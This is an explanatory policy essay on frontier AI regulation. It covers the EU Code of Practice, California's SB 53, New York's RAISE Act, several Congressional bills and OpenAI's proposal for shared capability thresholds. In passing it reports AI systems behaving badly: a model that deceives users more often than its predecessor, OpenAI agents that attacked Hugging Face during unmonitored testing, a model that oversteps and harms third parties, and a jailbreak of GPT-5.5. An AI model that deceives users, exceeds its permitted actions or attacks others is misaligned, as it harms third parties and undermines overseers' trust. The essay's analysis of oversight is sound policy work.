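The Code has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has found acceptable. Such a model doesn't need independent outside evaluation, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

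This saves work on minor updates. To use it, the developer compares the two models on relevant benchmarks and checks for known differences in their design, behavior and safeguards that could raise the risk. The developer also has to know the reference model well, which is easiest if it is one of the developer's own models.

The check on behavior matters because two models can score alike on tests of biology or hacking even if the newer one deceives its users more often. OpenAI found this problem in GPT-6.1 Astra because it tested for deception. A developer that tested only abilities might know of no difference between the models and conclude, honestly but wrongly, that the new one was similarly safe. An outside evaluator might catch the mistake, but the exemption removes the duty to have one.

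The Code allows open weights but requires safeguards that are robust enough for the planned release, including against attempts to retrain the model. One measure it suggests is to withhold the weights at first and give only vetted users access. In practice, a developer that wants to publish weights has to show that the risk would be acceptable even after a capable attacker had retrained the model. OpenAI tried to apply a similar test to gpt-oss. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk.

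The security rules are looser. A developer does not have to protect weights from theft once it has published them, or protect a model that is less capable than one already available to download. The second exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But it also means that a developer has fewer closed models to secure each time a rival releases a stronger open model.

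### What the Commission can do

Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

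So the Commission can overrule a developer's judgement, but usually only after the release. A late order can still prevent most of the harm from a hosted model, but would prevent much less from a model with open weights.

### California enforces the company's own promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. The framework must describe how the developer sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and reviews both before it deploys a model. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards have to be, and it doesn't add a condition for stopping a release if the framework has none.

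The law does make breaking a published promise a violation of state law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe, and employees who face retaliation for reporting problems can sue. Without this law, the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would have been only public criticism.

Amendments weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. An analysis by the California Legislature lists changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Another made developers' risk assessments confidential for models used internally, which is how OpenAI was using its agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

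California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. The duty to publish a framework applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum. A company can also lose customers and investors because of a lawsuit, so $1 million understates the deterrent. But if a week's delay costs a company tens of millions, the fine alone won't make it wait.

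A law that enforces promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to a precise limit can break the law by exceeding it, but violations are much harder to prove if the developer commits to "an overall judgment", as xAI now does. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. Keeping them separate may just be good administration, but it could also let a company make its more ambitious promises in a document it doesn't regard as legally binding.

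According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. How California applies it therefore matters elsewhere, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Trust but Verify*.

### New York dropped its ban

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it, was much stronger. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The developer would have judged the risk first, but the state could have challenged that judgement in court. This too was a conditional rule, because safeguards affect the risk of deployment and so would have counted in the judgement.

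Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended law removed the ban and a requirement to hire an independent auditor every year. WAMC (2025), a public radio network, reported that industry lobbyists pushed Governor Kathy Hochul to remove the ban and that she agreed. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators then strengthened her text somewhat.

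The final version of New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can also write rules. This may let New York demand more detail than California does, but the office probably could not restore a ban that the legislature removed.

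In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks as the basis for regulation. New York lawmakers, at least, settled on that approach only after giving up a stricter one.

### The bills in Congress

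By the end of 2026, some members of Congress wanted to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, is a licensing law under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organizations would check the models. The act would work as a conditional rule if the regulator considers safeguards such as filters and account checks, and as a stop-ship rule if it considers only the underlying model's capabilities.

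Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described a narrower emergency power, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The outline also provides for civil penalties.

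Requiring testing before internal deployment would be an important change, because most current rules focus on public release. It still might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened while OpenAI was measuring what a research model could do. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed that monitoring was missing, but only if their job included checking that the tests themselves were safe.

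The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability doesn't require anyone to define a threshold. In the last worked example, a model that often overstepped caused 0.032 serious harms a year, compared with 0.008 for its predecessor. If the developer has to pay $1 billion for each serious harm, reducing the model's rate to its predecessor's cuts the expected bill from $32 million to $8 million a year, so the fix is worth up to $24 million a year. The incentive weakens for the worst outcomes, since a company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage.

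The most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Under this draft, the government could have set a limit when Anthropic declared in November that its threshold for automated AI research had been crossed, even though Anthropic's own policy let it continue.

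The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would take effect in mid-2028. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. The current version relies on independent verification organizations and would let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet beforehand. The bill has changed a good deal since its first draft in June, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

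Other drafts show that a federal law could also leave the public with less protection. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a September Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws. A draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

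The government already has some power to stop a release. It used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as formalizing what the Trump administration now does. The White House's AI task force has also told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. A statute with a published standard would at least let a developer know in advance what requirements it had to meet, which Anthropic could not know in June.

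### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI proposed its own version of a common rule on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Downes (2026) quotes the post's two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. The second says that going past each successive threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

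The second principle is a conditional rule for the whole industry that covers further progress as well as release. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on the limits among themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI argues, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. This disadvantage mostly disappears if the others accept the same rule.

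OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Suppose a model gives three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity (lower is better) is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

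Perplexity has some appeal as a shared measure because it takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, whereas results on a hacking test can jump from no successes to several. But developers would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data and correct for the different ways their models divide text into pieces. Perplexity is also a poor guide to any particular danger. Moonshot traced part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to security tasks late in training, and a model can improve at such tasks without predicting ordinary text any better, so the other tests would have to detect that improvement.

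ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first safety check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but leaves open both the exact threshold and how a developer would pass. Downes considers the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would be a real constraint if someone other than the developer set the pass mark. It is a fair worry about the first, because a limit that evolves can rise whenever a company is about to reach it.

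### Loopholes that a law could close

Self-judgement, where a company decides whether its own model is ready for release, is the easiest problem to remove on paper. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave that decision to the company, and the EU Code allows it to be corrected afterwards. The company loses the final decision before release only if someone else can withhold approval or block the model. Even then, a company could influence the result by choosing its own verifier, so under the MONITOR Act it would matter who picks and pays the verification organizations.

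The regulator also needs enough capacity to assess models. In a critique of an earlier OpenAI plan for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for government assessment is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If each developer released six major models a year and each model took a team three weeks to assess, the government would need 90 team-weeks a year, or two teams working 45 weeks each. That is manageable for public releases, but checking every important internal version could take many times as much work.

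A law can also make competitor clauses pointless by holding every developer it covers to the same minimum safeguards. SB 53 doesn't do this, and a developer that uses a competitor clause it wrote into its framework is still following that framework. A law could provide that a rival's conduct never lowers the required safeguards, while still letting regulators consider existing models when they estimate risk.

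The law needs a rule about when developers can weaken their safety frameworks before a release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter and required publication before a change took effect. The EU Code requires a record of each change and prompt notice to the AI Office, but that doesn't stop a developer from lowering a standard just before a launch. A law could apply changes that weaken a safeguard only to models whose testing starts at least 90 days after the change, while letting developers tighten their rules at any time. Under that rule, Claude Opus 4 would have had to meet the security standard as it stood before Anthropic narrowed it, eight days before the model's release.

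### Loopholes that would remain

No statute can make a weak test informative. Government evaluators face the same difficulties as a company's own staff, and an official standard that names particular tests may make those tests less informative, because every developer would then train for them. A regulator with the power to delay GPT-5.5's launch could have required that AISI get a working version of the final safeguards, but it would still have had to decide how much AISI's earlier six-hour jailbreak should count against the model.

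Open-weight models from abroad are even harder to regulate. The EU can apply its law to a foreign developer that offers a model on its market, and American law could stop companies in the United States from hosting one. Neither could reliably stop someone from downloading model weights published in a country with looser rules and running them privately. An attacker who could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home would not need to get past the filters on an American model, unless the American model were much more capable.

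This weakens the case for strict limits on a domestic model that is no more dangerous than the open ones, but not for limits on the most capable models. Those are still closed and some months ahead, so rules for them can still give defenders some time. A shared threshold would narrow the gap further only if developers in China also accepted it and someone could check that they complied.
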